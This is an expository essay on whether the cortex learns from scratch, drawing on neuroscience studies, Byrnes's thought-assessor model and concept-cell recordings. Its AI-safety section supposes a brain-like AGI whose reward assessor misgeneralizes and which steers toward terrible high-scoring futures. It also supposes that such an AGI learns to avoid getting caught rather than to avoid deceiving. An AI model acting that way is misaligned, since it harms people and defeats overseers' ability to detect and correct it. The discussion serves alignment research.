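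Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three monkeys that saw no faces. Their caretakers wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room. The three had toys, moving fur-covered surrogates and several play sessions a day, so they still had plenty to look at. The researchers then compared them with four normally raised monkeys using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood supply.

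The normal monkeys had four or five face patches each. In the face-deprived monkeys, selectivity for faces over objects was weak, varied from scan to scan, or was absent. These monkeys still had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places, and their maps of the visual field were normal. In the region where face patches usually form, an average of 311 cubic millimeters of tissue responded more to hands than to objects in the face-deprived monkeys, compared with 202 in the normal monkeys.

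The normal hand patches show that the unusual upbringing had not damaged the visual cortex in general. Experience could maintain face patches rather than create them, as Arcaro and colleagues acknowledge, but this is less likely because normal newborns do not have the patches. However, a scanner can miss scattered cells, and other researchers have found individual face-selective neurons in monkeys only five and a half weeks old. The experiment, which used three deprived monkeys, is strong evidence that face patches need experience, but it does not rule out a weaker inborn preference for faces.

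Primates tend to look at faces very early in life. In a letter, Livingstone and colleagues supported the view that structures beneath the cortex drive this early looking, but rejected the idea of an inborn face template. The monkeys raised without seeing faces looked at hands instead of faces.

An artificial network responded differently to a similar deprivation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every picture that contained a face from the training images of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. The trained network could still tell faces apart without significant deficits, and it had developed face-selective units, although these were less specific to faces than usual. The features AlexNet had learned from other objects also worked for faces. A selective response to faces therefore doesn't prove that a learner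 has an inborn face detector, or even that it has seen a face.

### Maps and line detectors before sight

Face patches need experience, but the maps on which they form appear much earlier in a monkey's life. In *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, Arcaro and Livingstone (2017) scanned two macaques at 10 and 18 days old to look for retinotopic maps, in which neighboring neurons respond to neighboring points in the visual field.

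The scanner detected almost no response to movies in the infant monkeys' visual cortex, so the researchers measured activity at rest. They reasoned that if an area is already distinct, its activity should correlate more with the matching area in the opposite half of the brain than with that area's neighbors. To locate the areas, they mapped 16 of them with visual tests when the same monkeys were more than 18 months old, then laid this map over the infant scans. Matching areas were the most strongly correlated, followed by their neighbors and then by distant areas. The areas also fell into the two broad visual pathways of adult monkeys, one toward the top of the brain and one toward the bottom.

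The two monkeys had been able to see for more than a week, so "at birth" in the paper's title is partly an inference. Still, ten days of vision is unlikely to have created the layout of the whole visual system. The finding is compatible with Byrnes's hypothesis, which treats large-scale wiring as innate. A map determines which part of the visual field each piece of cortex receives signals from, but the animal still has to learn what those signals mean.

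Neurons that detect lines are closer to inborn content. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported in 1963 that kittens with no experience of seeing have neurons in the visual cortex that respond most strongly to lines at particular angles. The reader who debated Byrnes brought up similar findings from animals whose eyelids researchers had sewn shut. If the cortex can detect lines before the animal has seen any, it seems to contain useful knowledge from the start.

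Byrnes asked whether this would still be true without retinal waves, the bursts of activity that sweep across the retina about once a minute before an animal can see. He had suggested that they could serve as fake visual data for learning in the womb. The reader answered that blocking the waves disrupts the visual cortex about as badly as being born without eyes does. One strain of mutant mice has less coordinated waves than usual. These mice fail to follow moving stripes, and their neurons respond to abnormal parts of the visual field.

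Other evidence confirms that the waves reach the cortex. According to *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits*, removing an eye reduces activity in the visual cortex of mice, whose eyes open about two weeks after birth. The waves also start at corresponding places and travel in the same direction in the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a visual center in the brainstem.

Xinxin Ge, Michael Crair and colleagues discovered in 2021 that the waves can prepare a mouse to respond to visual motion. For most of the time before a mouse's eyes open, the waves sweep across the retina in random directions. Williams's *Retinal Activity Prepares Blind Newborn Mice for Vision* describes how they then start to flow consistently in one direction. AAAS's *Spontaneous retinal waves simulate optical flow before neonatal mice can see* compares this to optic flow, the way a scene streams past a moving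 animal. When the researchers blocked a type of retinal cell, the directional flow stopped, and according to Big Think, the mice did not develop normal reactions to visual motion.

Ge and colleagues measured the altered responses in the superior colliculus, which Byrnes assigns to the Steering Subsystem. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that the brain can learn about motion before it sees any, but not that the cortex does.

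*ReWaRD* shows that retinal waves can also train an artificial network. It trained image-recognition networks on simulated waves before showing them real pictures. The networks developed features that closely match those of the human primary visual cortex, and their later performance improved about as much as that of networks given a state-of-the-art form of pre-training. Edge detectors in a newborn's cortex could therefore be learned. The title of *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* describes this well, because the animal inherits the activity that trains its cortex, but the cortex still has to learn from it.

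Some brain circuits work without any learning. Dániel Barabási, Gregor Schuhknecht and Florian Engert (2024) used an anesthetic to silence nerve impulses in zebrafish larvae while their brains developed. Once the drug had washed out, the fish could swim, and they turned to follow moving patterns with 75 to 90 percent accuracy. Fish have no six-layered cortex, so Byrnes could count the circuit as part of the Steering Subsystem. But the same experiment in a mammal would be a good test of his hypothesis. If edge detectors appeared in a cortex that had developed without nerve impulses, they would be inborn content.

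### Visual categories in two-month-old infants

By two months of age, human infants have more than edge and motion detectors. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, showed awake infants 36 pictures in an fMRI scanner. The pictures came from 12 categories, such as cats, trees, shopping carts and rubber ducks, with three in each. After discarding scans with too much movement, the researchers had data from 101 infants at about two months and 44 at about nine months. They also scanned 17 adults.

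For every pair of pictures, the researchers calculated how similar the resulting patterns of brain activity were. If an area represents categories, two different cats should produce more similar patterns than a cat and a shopping cart. The researchers could compare the whole set of similarities across ages, even though an infant's brain differs in size and shape from an adult's. In the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, the correlation between the infants' similarities and the adults' was 0.58 at two months and 0.65 at nine months.

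Categories were already present in the brain data at two months, even after the researchers controlled for the objects' size, color, elongation and compactness. The distinction between animate and inanimate things was also present, and its correlation with the brain data rose from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. Judging by where they look, infants do not make this kind of distinction until about ten months.

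O'Doherty and colleagues found no sign of categories, at two months or at nine, in an area on the side of the brain that comes before the category areas in the usual sequence of visual processing. This contradicts the expectation that the cortex matures area by area, with simple features first and categories later.

The researchers then compared the infants' brains with AlexNet, and the trained network matched them better than one with random weights. A version trained without category labels also matched them. This shows that a learner could acquire such categories from images alone, but not that the infants had done so. O'Doherty and colleagues leave the question open, though they doubt that experience accounts for everything, because two-month-olds have blurred vision and poor color vision. But Byrnes estimates that a two-month-old has already been awake for about 2.7 million seconds.

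Two limits of the study matter for Byrnes's hypothesis. Its correlations come from averages over many infants, and two scans of the same infant were no more alike than scans of different infants, so the data are weak evidence about any individual's categories. The study also measured what the cortex represents, but Byrnes defines learning from scratch by whether the cortex's outputs are useful. To challenge him, researchers would have to find the same categories at birth and show that they help the infant do something.

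### Firing sequences in tissue that never had a sense organ

Brain organoids are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. They have no eyes or ears, so any order in their activity must arise without sensory experience. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues placed slices of organoids on a chip that could record from 1,024 of its 26,400 sites at a time. The neurons fired in bursts that lasted a few hundred milliseconds, separated by several seconds of relative quiet.

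In eight human organoids, an average of 28 percent of the recorded neurons fired at least twice in every burst. These "backbone" neurons tended to fire in the same order from burst to burst. When the researchers shuffled the recordings while preserving the overall firing rates, the sequences disappeared. They found similar sequences in slices of cortex from newborn mice, but not in neurons they had separated and regrown on a flat surface. The sequences therefore seem to depend on how neurons assemble into three-dimensional tissue.

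In the version published in Nature Neuroscience in 2025, van der Molen and colleagues conclude that the sequences do not depend on experience and that a preconfigured architecture constrains them. UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), goes further and describes the sequences as instructions for understanding the world. The experiment doesn't support that description, because an organoid has no world to understand or body to control, and nobody has shown that any particular sequence represents anything. The review *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* also treats organoid activity as immature and much simpler than that of a developed brain.

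The result fits the neuroscientist György Buzsáki's view, quoted in *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture*, that the brain comes with preconfigured dynamics and that sensations do not build its circuits. In his analogy, a young brain has a dictionary of nonsense words, and experience attaches some of them to events. Byrnes sees no conflict with his own hypothesis. He compares Buzsáki's account to the lottery ticket hypothesis in machine learning, the idea that a large random network contains a few small networks that happen to suit a task, and that training makes use of them.

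A list of the neural sequences present at birth would not help anyone read an adult brain. Two newborns might share a sequence, but its meaning would depend on what each later experienced.

### How genes could supply useful starting weights

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that animals owe most of their abilities to innate wiring rather than to clever learning algorithms. A newborn animal often has to act before it has learned much. Its genes can't specify every connection in its brain, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck, so they must contain compact rules for building useful circuits.

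The genome is far too small to specify every connection in the brain. If a human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, specifying the target of each connection takes about 36 bits, or 450 terabytes for all of them. Byrnes relied on this mismatch in the case of the cerebellum.

But a small genome could still specify useful wiring if the wiring is regular enough. Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested this on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They used a small network to generate the weights of a much larger one. This could compress the full list of weights by several orders of magnitude, and in some cases the larger network, before any training of its own, performed nearly as well as a fully trained one. So the size of the genome doesn't prove that the cortex starts out useless. But the experiment doesn't show that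 real genes use such compression in the cortex.

Byrnes's main complaint about Zador's 2019 paper is that it treats the brain as a whole and doesn't consider that the cortex and the brainstem might be very different. A foal can walk within hours of birth, for example, but this innate ability might come from the brainstem and spinal cord.

He could give the same answer to the evolutionary psychologists who believe in innate modules, and to Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge, which holds that infants are born with systems for reasoning about things such as objects and numbers. *The development of upright face perception depends on evolved orientation-specific mechanisms* (Duchaine, Rezlescu and colleagues, 2023) describes a man whose head has been tilted back between his shoulder blades since birth, so most of the faces he has seen were upside down relative to his own. If only experience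 mattered, he should recognize upside-down faces better than upright ones. In tests, he detected and matched both about equally well, which suggests that evolved mechanisms and experience both contribute.

That study tested behavior, so it can't show whether the evolved mechanism is in the cortex. Byrnes can attribute any innate ability to the brainstem until someone traces it to the cortex. Studies of behavior alone will therefore rarely refute his hypothesis, though it is still testable.

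### When learning begins in a growing brain

The reader who asked when initialization ends in a growing brain also explained why the question is hard. A growing brain produces activity while it is still building its circuits. That activity strengthens some connections, removes others and adds new ones, and the changed circuits then produce different activity. The reader concluded that where to draw the line between initialization and learning is a matter of taste.

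The reader agreed with Byrnes that strong innate tendencies are logically compatible with learning from scratch, but asked why it was useful to insist that the weights contain no inborn information. A learning rule could put that information there almost immediately. In the most extreme case, the rule's first step would set every connection to its adult value, and the cortex would go from useless to fully competent in a moment without having learned anything from its surroundings.

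Requiring useful content to come from the signals a learner receives would exclude this case. Under that rule, an edge detector trained by retinal waves still counts as learned, because the waves are signals that the cortex receives. Yet genes control what kind of waves the retina produces, and every healthy member of the species may end up with such a detector. The reader eventually accepted that a program could learn from scratch and reach much the same state as a brain, but still doubted that real brains develop this way. The first point is enough for Byrnes's argument about AI, since engineers can choose to start with random weights regardless of how brains evolved.

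For interpreting a cortex-like model, how similar the results of learning are across learners matters more than when learning began. An edge detector that retinal waves produce in the same area of every brain is as easy to find in another brain as an inherited one.

### What a partly prewired cortex would change

The cortex develops areas for some learned categories in predictable places, even though those categories can't have played a part in its evolution. People have an area for text only if they have learned to read. Adults who played a great deal of Pokémon as children have an area that responds to the game's characters. Young monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart developed areas for those symbols, again in consistent places.

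Arcaro and Livingstone use maps that exist before experience to explain where face and scene areas develop. The part of the cortex that represents the center of the visual field responds more strongly to small and curved shapes, while the part that represents the edges responds more strongly to large shapes and straight lines. Monkeys and people look directly at faces, so faces repeatedly activate the part that represents the center, which gradually becomes specialized for them. Buildings and landscapes fill the whole visual field, and scene areas develop in the part that represents the edges.

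Op de Beeck, Pillet and Ritchie identify three influences on where a category area will form: which stimulus properties the tissue already prefers, how late in visual processing the tissue sits, and which regions outside the visual system it connects to. From these, a researcher could make a reasonable guess about where the area for a new category will form before anyone has learned the category. Arcaro and Livingstone speculate that similar maps extend to language and other abstract abilities. If they are right, the locations of some abstract concepts may be predictable too, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for vision.

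Such maps would make it easier to locate a concept that people already have in mind, but they would not label the individual neurons. To identify the Pokémon area, researchers had to show people Pokémon, and someone who had never heard of the game could have studied the same neurons for a long time without discovering what they responded to. The maps also wouldn't explain how a person uses a concept to predict or plan. The designers of a brain-like AI would gain little from discovering its basic layout, because they would have had to specify it themselves.

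Truly inborn concepts would be more helpful, because a label from one brain would carry over to others. But genes can only prepare a brain for things that mattered to its ancestors over many generations. They can't have reserved neurons for hubcaps or Alzheimer's disease, so an adult's concepts of these would have no such labels even if Byrnes is wrong about what newborns know.

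## Innate signals that give a few learned concepts a known meaning

Even if genes can't reserve neurons for a concept such as "colleague", people react strongly to things they understand only through such concepts. Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of another scientist whose work they admire. On Byrnes's account, much of the shame comes from the Steering Subsystem, which has no concept of a scientist. It also has no list of the cortical neurons that stand for one, much as a programmer looking at the unlabeled graph with 10 million nodes has no list of what the nodes stand for.

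Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the question of how symbols become connected to things in the world. Byrnes's proposed solution would give a brain, or an AI built like one, a small set of signals whose meaning people could know in advance.

### Why genes can't point to a learned concept

Genes can build a link from the tongue's sugar receptors to the brainstem because both form in predictable places, but the neurons that represent the concept "descendants" differ from one person to the next, so genes can't build a link to them.

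The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made a general version of this argument in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees, and plan to reward it according to how many trees it believes there are. Before training, they can't write code that reads this number from the network, because they don't know which circuits will represent trees, or how. Turner infers that, for the same reason, genes can't specify a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death, family or status. Signals from the sense organs are an exception. A circuit connected to the retina could detect cute faces and trigger a reward, since the retina's output neurons are in predictable places.

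Concepts might also form in predictable positions relative to one another, so that a circuit could locate the concept of a person by its distance from the edge detectors. Turner rejects this because people born blind have a very different layout of functional areas. A circuit that relied on the usual position would fail to locate the concept in their brains, yet they also care about others.

Turner initially estimated about a 4 percent chance that genes directly access several interesting mental events, then raised it to 8 percent after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In August 2022 Turner lowered it to 3 percent, partly because of research that traced the supposedly innate pecking of chicks to movements they make inside the egg.

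*The heritability of human values*, a critique from behavior genetics (the study of how genes influence behavior), objects that genes never need to "scan" a finished trait to build it. If they did, it argues, evolution could not have produced a spine or a retina. But a spine has the same layout in nearly everyone, so genes can build muscles to fit bones whose positions are predictable. In reply, Byrnes accepted that most people may store the concept of death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even within the same millimeter. He doubted that it involves the same individual neurons, since cultures understand death differently and young children lack the concept.

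Another point in the critique is that people partly inherit their values. Byrnes agrees, and finds twin studies compelling. He suggests that genes affect values by affecting what people find rewarding. Someone whose innate rewards favor authoritarian ideas might not encounter any in a sheltered childhood, but would probably come across them as an adult and find them attractive. If so, genes could influence political values without any link to the neurons that represent politics.

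Two readers of Turner's essay proposed ways that genes could access learned concepts. One suggested that genes could supply a few rough examples of a concept, and that the brain could then search for the neuron that responds most strongly to all of them. Turner agreed that this could work but expected most such schemes to fail in practice. The other reader noted that animals had circuits for hunger and danger long before they had a cortex. If the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, its concepts of food and danger will be tied to those old circuits from the start. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but knew of no evidence that such ties give genes meaningful access to abstract concepts.

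Byrnes's solution has something in common with both proposals. It finds concepts by example, and an old circuit decides what counts as an example.

### How a thought assessor learns

In *Intro to brain like AGI safety 4 the short term predictor*, Byrnes describes a circuit that learns to anticipate one particular signal. It receives many context signals, many of which may be irrelevant, and produces one output. A supervisor signal supplies the correct answer afterward. For example, a golfer who often gets hit in the face half a second after someone shouts "Fore!" will learn to flinch at the shout. The blow is the supervisor signal, and everything the golfer saw and heard just before it is the context.

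A thought assessor is a predictor of this kind whose supervisor signal comes from the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes thinks the brain has many of them, mostly in the striatum and amygdala. Each predicts one innate signal, such as the taste of sugar, goosebumps or the urge to cry.

Imagine an assessor in a child's brain that predicts sugar on the tongue. It receives input from two cortical units. One happens to respond to a candy jar, and the other to a doorbell, but nothing in the assessor records this. Each unit is either active (1) or silent (0). The assessor multiplies each unit's activity by a weight and adds the results to get its prediction. It then changes each weight by

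0.5 × (sugar signal − prediction) × the unit's activity

Both weights start at zero. These are the results of six made-up trials:

| Trial | Jar unit | Doorbell unit | Sugar signal | Prediction | Jar weight afterward | Doorbell weight afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
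| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.063 |

In trial 2 the doorbell rings by coincidence while the child is eating candy, so the doorbell unit gains some weight. It loses most of that weight in trials 3 and 5, when the doorbell rings and no sugar follows. After six trials, the sight of the jar produces a prediction of 0.938, and the doorbell alone produces 0.063.

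Anyone who knows where the supervisor signal comes from can now tell that a high output means the child's brain expects sugar. The inputs are still unlabeled. The weight of 0.938 shows that the jar unit predicts sugar, but a unit for birthday parties or the word "dessert" might have ended up with a similar weight.

The output is readable only because the supervisor signal has a known meaning. Byrnes guesses that the cerebellum contains about 300,000 short-term predictors, and some of them anticipate signals from the cortex. If one of these predictors learns to predict when cortical neuron 187238 will fire, its output means only that this neuron is about to fire, and nobody knows what the neuron stands for.

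A simple assessor can also learn the wrong association. If someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when their brainstem detects a spider, an assessor for alarm might connect the alarm to the singer. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that the brainstem prevents this by forcing the person's attention onto what they see and letting the assessor learn only then, so that it connects the alarm to spiders. Afterward, hearing that there is a spider behind them could set off the alarm without any innate detector responding to one.

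The same ability to generalize makes the output harder to interpret. Byrnes describes an assessor that has learned to predict a cringe when its owner is about to get punched in the stomach. The thought of someone else getting punched activates some of the same cortical units, so the assessor gives a weaker version of the same output. An observer who read only that output could mistake sympathy for fear. The Steering Subsystem also needs more information to tell the two cases apart, and Byrnes proposes a separate signal that indicates when a person is thinking about another human.

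### Evidence from animals

Imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to something it sees soon after hatching, is an example of a crude detector guiding what an animal learns. Goslings follow a conspicuous object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. In nature this is almost always their mother, but goslings without her have followed other animals, boots and boxes.

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes explains this with an assessor he calls MOMMY. During the three-hour window, a visual center in the gosling's brainstem sends a supervisor signal whenever it detects something roughly like a parent. The assessor learns what that object looks like, then permanently stops learning when the window closes. Its output travels along a connection that genes can specify, so innate circuits can use it to reward the gosling for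 staying close to the object.

The boots and boxes are evidence that the innate detector is very undiscriminating, so "mother" is a slightly wrong label for the assessor. "Whatever set off the detector during those three hours" would be more accurate. Byrnes considers his explanation plausible but says he hasn't read the imprinting research deeply enough to know whether it is correct. The goslings' behavior shows that they learn from some innate preference, but it can't show that their brains contain the kind of assessor he describes.

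Some innate abilities in mammals don't need the cortex. Byrnes cites a 1982 paper by Carter, Witt, Kolb and Whishaw, according to which infant rats still "appear to suckle normally" after their cortex is surgically removed. He infers that the rats could find their mother's nipple, perhaps by smell. This is evidence that innate detectors exist outside the cortex, but not that they teach the cortex anything.

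Faces are a more doubtful case. Asterisk describes the superior colliculus as a mostly innate visual system that quickly detects motion, faces and threats. Byrnes is less certain that these detectors are in the superior colliculus, and he has criticized the methods of some studies on the subject. The monkeys that grew up without seeing faces looked at hands instead, so whatever directs a young monkey's gaze may be less specific than a face detector.

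The best evidence for internal teaching signals comes from songbirds. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practices thousands of times. Dopamine neurons in its brain respond according to whether a note moves closer to the memorized song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The bird's brain therefore compares each note with something it has learned, as Byrnes's theory requires, and can switch the teaching off. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning center called the mushroom body. This anatomy would suit a brain with many separate assessors, but it doesn't prove that the compartments work that way.

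A few innate signals might also give meaning to a longer chain of concepts. In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed a computer model of how infants might learn to recognize hands and follow people's gaze. The model has an innate cue for events in which one thing makes another move, and it labels the likely cause as a hand. It then uses these hands and an innate face detector to learn gaze direction, on the assumption that people tend to look toward their hands. Each concept supplies the training signal for the next. The model shows that such a chain can work, but it doesn't show that infants use one. An engineer who copied the model would know roughly what each step was supposed to learn, but any error in the hand detector would carry over into the gaze detector.

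### Assessors compared with probes

A transformer that only learns to predict text has no assessors, but researchers can add something very similar called a probe, which is a small predictor trained on the network's internal activity. To make a probe for sugar, they could collect 1,000 sentences, mark the ones that mention sugar, record the network's activity as it processes each sentence, and adjust the probe's weights with the rule from the candy example. Like an assessor's output, the probe's output has a known meaning because of its training signal, which people supply in this case. The network's own units remain unlabeled. Researchers would need experiments to find out how well this works on language models.

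The signals differ in how much human effort they need and which concepts they can label. A sugar receptor can label every mouthful for a lifetime without human effort, but it can't label honesty. People can label examples of honesty, though they have to find the examples and agree on them.

Researchers can remove an ordinary probe without changing what the network does, but the brain's assessors trigger reactions and help determine rewards. A mistake in an assessor therefore changes what a person does and later learns. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to depend on assessors in the same way, so its makers would have to choose some of the assessors' training signals before building it. This would guarantee at least a few readable outputs, which an ordinary transformer doesn't have unless someone adds probes.

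Byrnes also proposes assessors purely for interpretability, with no effect on the AI's rewards. These would be probes. He suggests 30,000 of them, one for every word in the dictionary, and thinks even 10 million might increase the AGI's computing needs by only 1 percent. Ten million assessors wouldn't necessarily label every node in his example graph of 10 million nodes, because one assessor may draw on thousands of nodes and people can train assessors only for concepts they already have. Byrnes worries that the resulting view of the world model would be "rather small, foggy, and distorted".

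Of the three levels of readability, an assessor helps with locating a concept, because its largest weights lead to units that predict the signal. It doesn't show what else those units stand for or how the AI uses them in a plan.

### Teaching an AI about human flourishing

No receptor detects human flourishing, so an engineer who wanted an assessor for it would need another source of supervision. Byrnes suggests having the AI watch many YouTube videos. People would mark, second by second, when a video shows a good example of human flourishing or when someone says "human flourishing". The assessor would probably connect most strongly to the AI's concept of human flourishing, if it had one, and more weakly to related concepts such as happiness and wisdom. The engineers would then reward the AI for each thought in proportion to the assessor's output.

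Byrnes calls this a lousy method that has more than zero chance of working. He agreed with a reader who objected that if the AI became more intelligent after its release, nobody could tell whether the assessor was generalizing wrongly.

The rule from the candy example shows how this could happen. Suppose one unit stands for flourishing and another for smiling faces, and both are active in every marked scene and silent in all the others. Their weights rise together until each reaches 0.5, and the assessor then makes no more errors on the videos. But a scene with smiles and no flourishing now scores 0.5, the same as a scene with flourishing and no smiles. More videos of the same sort would not change the weights. The engineers would need examples in which one concept appears without the other, and they might not realize these were missing.

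An AI that searches for high-scoring futures could make such errors much worse. No possible future would match its concept of human flourishing perfectly, and the closest match might be terrible. Byrnes imagines an AI that stops society from ever changing, because change would weaken the match, or one that replaces people with an endless game of The Sims.

The videos are also limited for concepts about the AI's own conduct. Footage of Alice deceiving Bob can train an assessor for deception between other people, but the engineers want the AI itself to avoid deceiving anyone. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem. If the engineers label the AI's own actions instead, they can mark only the lies they notice, so the assessor may learn to detect getting caught rather than deception.

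Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple monitor could detect when the AI's learned concepts no longer apply to its situation. The AI could then reject the plan it was considering. If this happened too often, the AI would get nothing done, and its makers would probably make it less cautious. They could instead shut it down each time, work out what it was thinking and assign a value by hand, but Byrnes doubts that they would have enough people or good enough interpretability tools to keep up. He also considers an AI that wants to ask for clarification. That desire would also rest on a learned concept, and the AI would have to decide how the concept applied if, for example, its supervisor was drunk or its question was leading.

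## Recordings from adult brains: how readable mature cortex is

Byrnes doubts that interpretability tools could keep up with a brain-like AGI. Nobody can check this on such an AI yet, but an adult human brain contains the kind of world model he describes, and neuroscientists have been trying to read it for decades. They can now find neurons that respond to a particular actress, map where the cortex responds to words about people or places, and reconstruct the gist of a story from brain scans, but in nearly every case they started from something they already had a word for.

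### Neurons that respond to one person

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find out where their seizures start. The electrodes stay in for a week or more, and fine wires at their tips can record individual neurons firing. Most of these recordings come from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cortex next to them.

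Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded 993 signals in eight patients, 343 from single neurons and the rest from small groups of neurons. The researchers showed each patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, six times each. They counted a response only if firing rose more than five standard deviations above its usual level. A few hours later, they showed the patient three to eight different pictures of each thing that had produced a response.

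Of the 993 signals, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same thing. One neuron fired for all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston on her own and for none of the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Eight signals responded both to pictures of a person or object and to the name. Neuroscientists call such neurons concept cells.

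Concept cells made up a higher proportion of a larger set of recordings. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings of 1,415 signals in 17 patients, who were each shown 100 to 150 pictures. Of these signals, 314 responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those also responded to the matching written name. The patients then learned a story about the things in the pictures. When they recalled it with no picture on the screen, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active before the patient named the corresponding person or object. A cell's label therefore applies to what patients think about as well as what they see.

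The label also seems to hold across stories. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, patients learned two different stories about the same person or place, and 97 percent of the neurons that responded to that person or place did so equally in both. If a cortex-like AI had units like these, people could label some of them just by showing it pictures.

They would still have to know what the AI believed. One signal in the 2005 recordings responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to a Baha'i temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. Someone who recognized both buildings but didn't know about the patient's mistake might have decided the signal stood for a style of roof.

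### What a hundred pictures leave open

Suppose that a patient knows 10,000 people, places and things, and that one of their neurons responds to 100 of them. Researchers choose 100 of the 10,000 at random and show the patient a picture of each. The chance that the neuron responds to exactly one picture is about

100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37

The neuron also has a 37 percent chance of responding to none and a 26 percent chance of responding to two or more. So 58 percent of such neurons that respond at all would appear to stand for a single thing, even though each responds to 100.

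A neuron that responds to only one thing in testing may still respond to many others. If it responds to 3 percent of everything the patient knows, it has about a 5 percent chance of staying silent through 100 random pictures (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So if the patient knows 10,000 things, researchers who showed 100 pictures without finding a second response couldn't confidently rule out that the neuron responds to 300 other things.

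The 2005 results suggest that most concept cells respond to more than one concept. If each neuron responded to only one of 10,000 things, 94 random pictures would trigger a response in less than 1 percent of neurons, but 13 percent of the signals responded. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the researchers chose pictures of familiar things and many signals came from several neurons. Still, Quian Quiroga and colleagues drew the same conclusion from how quickly they had found pictures that triggered responses.

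Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues used such data in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* to estimate how many neurons respond to each concept. The review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* gives the estimate as fewer than a million out of about a billion, with each neuron responding to 50 to 150 people or objects. It treats these figures as upper limits, because pictures that matter to the patient are more likely to get a response and half an hour of testing will miss the most selective neurons.

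When a neuron responds to a second concept, the link to the first sometimes makes sense once researchers find it, as with a neuron that responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. Other links are harder to put into words. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe a neuron that responded to the actors Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone. All three appeared in *Rocky* films, so the obvious label, "*Rocky* actors", would be wrong. The researchers attribute the neuron's responses to an association the patient had formed.

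Neurons that don't respond are a bigger gap. In the recordings by Niediek and colleagues, 1,076 of the 1,415 signals responded to none of the pictures, and any of them might have been a concept cell for something the researchers didn't show.

Researchers also disagree about what a neuron's response means. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, recorded 3,581 neurons in 19 patients and concluded that neurons respond to faces with similar visual features. On this view, a neuron that responds to a particular actress may also respond to many other faces that resemble hers. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* reports the same kind of code for objects.

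Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the evidence for such "feature neurons" comes from showing each picture once and counting any response two standard deviations above baseline. If background firing followed a bell curve, about one picture in 44 would pass that threshold by chance. They add that the responses, at 438 milliseconds, came too late to reflect visual perception. Visual similarity also can't explain why a neuron responds to Halle Berry's written name. But only 86 of the 314 selective signals in the 2026 recordings passed a test of that kind, so the others could still be labelled either "this actress" or "faces of roughly this shape".

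### Neurons that respond to mixtures

The medial temporal lobe may be the easiest part of the cortex to label. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020) found that neurons there respond to a person's identity in a nearly all-or-nothing way, while neurons in the neocortex, the six-layered part of the cortex, respond in a graded way. Arruda and Quian Quiroga think the neocortex stores general knowledge in a more distributed form, and that concept cells in the medial temporal lobe act as pointers to it. Most of a person's world model would then be in the neocortex, where neurons may be harder to label.

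Jamali, Grannan and colleagues recorded from one such area, the left prefrontal cortex, while 13 patients listened to sentences during brain surgery (*Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, 2024). They used a computer model of word meaning to sort the words into nine groups, such as food, animals, actions and family members. Of 287 neurons, 48 responded selectively to at least one group.

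The preferences were fairly weak. On a scale where 1 means that a neuron responds to only one group and 0 means that it responds equally to all nine, the selective neurons in the main set of recordings averaged 0.32. The preferences also depended on context. When patients heard the same words in random order, the average for the neurons tested fell from 0.34 to 0.19. A label like "food neuron" is therefore only approximate, and it fits better when the words form sentences.

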